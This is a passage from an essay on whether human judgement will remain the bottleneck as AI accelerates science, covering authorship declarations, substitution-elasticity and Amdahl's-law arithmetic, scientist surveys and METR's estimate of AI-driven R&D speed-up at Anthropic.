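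Mathematicians have drawn up a similar rule. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and signed by more than 2,600 people, asks them to "affirm the humanity of authorship". It states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". This is a recommendation, and it would have little point if machines could never do anything that might earn credit. The declaration also makes a factual claim, that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". That is true of the labour that went into the theories a model learned from. It is harder to defend for the labour of finding a particular proof. Claude did much of that labour in November, and the declaration describes the technology as it was in May.

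In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman objects that the declaration's concern with attribution risks putting individual credit ahead of progress in the field. Bachman contrasts this concern with the view that proven mathematics is the product of humanity as a whole. According to McBurnett, the mathematician Pavel Etingof and the historian Slava Gerovitch expect the whole system of credit to weaken. They compare mathematicians to a city that uses gold as money and then receives visitors who can make as much gold as they like. The city would soon need another currency, and they hope that for mathematicians it will be understanding, judgment and teaching.

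The declaration's insistence on responsibility is a better argument. When a published theorem turns out to be wrong, somebody has to answer questions, correct the record and perhaps lose some reputation. Tan makes the same demand of scientists, who can't excuse a bad result by saying that the AI told them so. The need for someone answerable is real and existed before anyone wrote a rule about it, but the law already holds companies, which are not human beings, answerable for their products. Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities confer this kind of standing, and that communities have changed their minds before about who can have it. They write that it would be hard to deny future AI systems the same status if those systems could answer for their claims as scientists do.

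These rules mostly create a requirement, much as a marathon requires running because its rules forbid vehicles. There can be excellent reasons for such a rule, and a marathon would be pointless without it, but someone who only needs to reach the finish can drive. Vaccines and primality tests are useful to people who only need the result, while a mathematician who wants to know why the zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line has to work through some of the mathematics.

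A requirement that people create can still have real effects. Tao's rule would allow publication only if authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on their result. Under that rule, Alpöge would have had to wait, because he had not yet mastered large parts of his own proof. The 17 million lines that Sernau and the others worked from would have stayed unpublished until he or someone else could explain them.

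## Whether human work remains the bottleneck

If journals adopted Tao's rule, every result would have to wait until a person could explain it, and machines that found results faster would mostly lengthen the queue. Economists argue more generally that even if machines do most of the work of research, the part people still have to do will be the bottleneck. It will be the slowest necessary step, so it will limit the pace of research however fast the other steps become.

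### Human work and machine work

Economists often write output, *Y*, as a combination of human work, *H*, and machine work, *M*:

*Y* = [*aH*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*M*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of human work. The number *r*, which can't exceed 1, determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other, usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*). If machine work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of machine work to human work by about 2 per cent if the elasticity is 2, but by only about half a per cent if it is 1/2.

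The table gives output when *a* is 0.5.

| *H* | *M* | *Y* if *r* = −1 | *Y* if *r* is almost 0 | *Y* if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

When *r* is −1, the formula becomes 1/*Y* = 0.5/*H* + 0.5/*M*. More machine work shrinks 0.5/*M* towards zero but leaves 0.5/*H* unchanged, so if *H* is 1, output never exceeds 2. When *r* is 0.5, the formula becomes *Y* = (0.5√*H* + 0.5√*M*)². With *H* still at 1 and *M* at 100, output is (0.5 + 5)² = 30.25. Without any human work, it is still 5² = 25.

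When *r* is −1, the two kinds of work have to go together. People are then like a tiler's adhesive, because a tiler who has run low on it can't lay a bigger floor by buying more tiles. When *r* is 0.5, the other kind of work can substitute for people's, just as a tiler who runs out of one brand of tile can use another.

In the middle case, as *r* approaches 0, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*HM*). Output is zero without human work, but with even a little of it, enough machine work can raise output to any level. If *H* is only 0.01 and *M* is 10,000, for example, output is 10. So human work could be indispensable without limiting how far progress goes.

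### Speeding up 5 per cent of a project

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the best-known argument about bottlenecks in 1967, while writing about machines with many processors. By Amdahl's law, if one part of a job takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* times as long as before.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies this to biomedical research. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project, and AI makes them a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.95 + 0.05/100, or 0.9505, of its former time. A 100-week project would then take about 95 weeks, and would still take 95 if AI did those stages instantly. This is the same arithmetic as the formula with *r* = −1, if *Y* is the number of projects finished per year and the slow stages have a weight of 0.95.

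Not all of the other 95 per cent is human thinking, though. Blekhman's list of delays includes 12 to 18 months to get a grant, approvals for work with animals and people, and mice that take many months to breed and sometimes have to age before they produce useful results. A machine scientist working with mice would face the same delay. Grant committees are human, but they could decide faster without being more intelligent. Blekhman also describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. He credits its speed to an in-house animal laboratory, protocols approved in advance and vets on standby, rather than to the AI.

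Amdahl's law also assumes that the remaining stages keep their length, but in research an early stage can change a later one. Suppose the 95 weeks are spent testing five candidate drugs in turn, for 19 weeks each, and only the fifth works. If better thinking put the working drug second, testing would take 38 weeks. Thinking takes up 5 per cent of this project's time, but improving it could shorten the whole project by more than half.

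### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such steps weak links. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), he used them to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. A factory with excellent machines produces little if the electricity keeps failing. Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones later applied the idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well.

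Weak links make the early gains from automation small. Suppose a project has ten stages of equal length, done one after another. If machines make one stage instantaneous, research goes 1.11 times as fast. If they do the same for five stages, it goes twice as fast, and for nine, ten times as fast. Human work stops limiting the speed only when machines take over the tenth stage too. Early gains would therefore be small whether machines can never do the last stage or will do it in a few years.

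Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from accessory work, which it does not. Human work is a bottleneck in the formula when *r* is −1 and accessory when *r* is 0.5. As an economy grows, bottleneck work becomes scarcer relative to everything else, so automating it becomes more profitable. Restrepo concludes that an economy with ever more computing power would eventually automate all of its bottleneck work and might leave people some of the accessory work. But he assumes that computers can do any economically valuable work. If they could not frame scientific problems, the incentive to automate that work would grow, but no one could act on it.

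Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect judgement to remain a human task longest. They divide research into four stages: asking a question, proposing a possible answer, designing a test and carrying it out. AI does well where data are plentiful, as AlphaFold did. Where data are sparse, scientists rely on judgement, which for Agrawal and his colleagues includes weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and seeing analogies. They argue that human judgement is "likely to remain indispensable" in at least some of the stages.

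They limit this claim to about ten years and do not rule out that AI will eventually have such judgement. They build their model on the assumption that machines cannot yet replace human judgement, and nothing in the model supports that assumption. It is reasonable for 2026, since even the best AI models were barely better than chance at choosing between research proposals in *TASTE*.

Their model also gives judgement a weaker role than the word "bottleneck" suggests. They calculate scientific productivity by multiplying the productivity of the four stages:

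scientific productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

If any of the four is zero, the product is zero, so every stage is necessary. But doubling any one of them doubles the total, however poor the others are. If AI made the design of tests 100 times as productive, science would be 100 times as productive even if its questions didn't improve. This resembles the case where *r* is almost 0, in which people are necessary but there is no ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues are right that a weak stage lowers the total, but in this model, unlike under Amdahl's law, progress in another stage can always compensate for it.

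### More hypotheses than anyone can test

In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, as Gamble reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as computing and analysis get easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and checking results.

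A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even as research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to propose 10 hypotheses a month and test all of them. With AI, it proposes 20 and tests 12. After a year, it has tested 144 hypotheses instead of 120, and another 96 are waiting.

In a laboratory like this one, physical work and human checking now hold research back, rather than a shortage of ideas. The scientists in the survey also reported spending a good deal of time verifying what AI produced. Choosing ideas well matters more too. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay points out that if ideas multiply faster than experiments, the ranking of ideas determines more of what gets tested. The reader suggests testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the favourites to check whether the ranking is any good.

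People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. Thomas Kwa (2026) recalls a trial from early 2025 in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Inexperience was part of the reason, and the tools have improved greatly since, but the result is a reason to prefer experiments to people's own estimates.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports such an experiment. The company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, free access to Claude Code for two months. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts if AI speeds up data analysis and something else delays the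 paper. However, six months is a short time to finish a social science project. The two groups also differed less than the design suggests, because many people in the control group used AI anyway. For example, 42 per cent of those with free access used AI for analysis, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble that discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". His claim is about the present, and it covers pipetting as well as judgement.

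### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

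The main public measurement is an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

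The figure depends on how it is calculated. Other reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where machines were already strongest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which is directly relevant to the economists' argument. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasons for this finding.

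Computing power complicates the estimate further, because researchers must run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

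Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, applies similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), but works back from the pace of discovery to the labour it requires. If labour and computing power matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, because the pace depends on the square root of labour. So if AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Tadepalli and Cotra disagree about how much AI has contributed, but in both models a shortage of computing power holds research back, and more human thinking would only partly make up for it.

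### What eight times as much code implies

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, its size wouldn't show how well machine work replaces human work. Suppose the pace of progress, *Y*, rose from 1 to 1.9 while human work, *H*, stayed at 1 and *a* was 0.5. If *r* is −1, machine work must have grown 19-fold, and the pace is already close to its ceiling of 2. If *r* is 0.5, machine work has only about tripled, and the pace has no ceiling.

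Kwa, who is also at METR, uses a second observation to narrow the range. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and estimates how easily code can replace their other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues.

If code couldn't replace any other research work, researchers would want more code only in proportion to that work. They could at most double the other work, by spending all their time on it, so they would never write eight times as much code. With an elasticity of 1/2, they would write that much only if each hour of coding had become about 23 times as productive, and they would then spend 17 per cent of their time coding. Kwa finds anything more extreme implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 1/2.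 For elasticities from 1/2 to 2, researchers' total output rises by a factor of about 2.8.

Kwa offers this as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree. The eightfold figure may exaggerate the change, because AI often uses more lines to do the same thing, and people now write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa also quotes Anthropic's April 2026 description of the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

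An elasticity of 1/2 corresponds to an *r* of −1, so Kwa's lower limit still allows a ceiling. The ceiling would be higher, though, because people who no longer need to code can do more of their other work. If coding took half their time and then became instantaneous, they could do twice as much other work, which would raise *H* from 1 to 2 and the ceiling from 2 to 4.

### Which work counts as human

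Kwa's elasticity is between coding and other tasks, whoever does them. Reading it as an elasticity between machines and people assumes that machines do the coding and only people can do the rest. Anyone who labels one kind of work *H* and the other *M* in the economists' formula makes the same assumption.

Suppose choosing problems and carrying out research complement each other so strongly that *r* is −1. People do one unit of choosing and machines do 100 units of carrying out, so output is 1.98. If a machine adds nine equally good units of choosing, output rises to 18.2. If the people then leave and the machine supplies all ten units, output is still 18.2. In this example, machines can replace the people who choose problems even though the task itself remains necessary.

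De Prony's workshop had a bottleneck of this sort. However quickly his mathematicians chose their formulas, they had to wait for 70 or 80 people to do the additions. An economist could have estimated correctly that more formulas would not make up for a lack of adding. But the economist could not have told from that estimate that a machine could add, just as nobody could have predicted the tractor from a similar estimate for horses in 1900.

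Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) shows that AI's effect on scientific output depends heavily on which tasks it takes over. Anthropic's economists analysed 207,000 research sessions and calculated how AI might change output. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's current abilities, but rises up to 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every non-physical stage. The economists present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. In the second scenario, the remaining bottleneck is physical work rather than human judgement.

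Automation can also create new work for people. In an essay for the OECD, Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri describe how laboratories that automated repetitive jobs such as pipetting then needed people to prepare and supervise the robots and to check and standardise much larger quantities of data. These tasks could not be automated at the time, and they mostly fell to junior researchers. So there may always be some work for people to do, even if every particular task is eventually automated. But people would be structurally necessary only if some task were beyond every possible machine.

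People and machines already share some of the work of choosing research questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. An economist would have trouble deciding how much of the resulting question to count as *H*.

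In all of these studies, scientists get more help from machines but remain in charge, so the studies measure the effect of raising *M*. Whether human intelligence is necessary depends on what happens when *H* falls to zero, where the formula gives an output of 0 if *r* is −1 and 25 if *r* is 0.5. To measure that, researchers would have to let machines choose the problems at some laboratories, without people overruling them, and compare the results after several years with those of similar laboratories where people chose.
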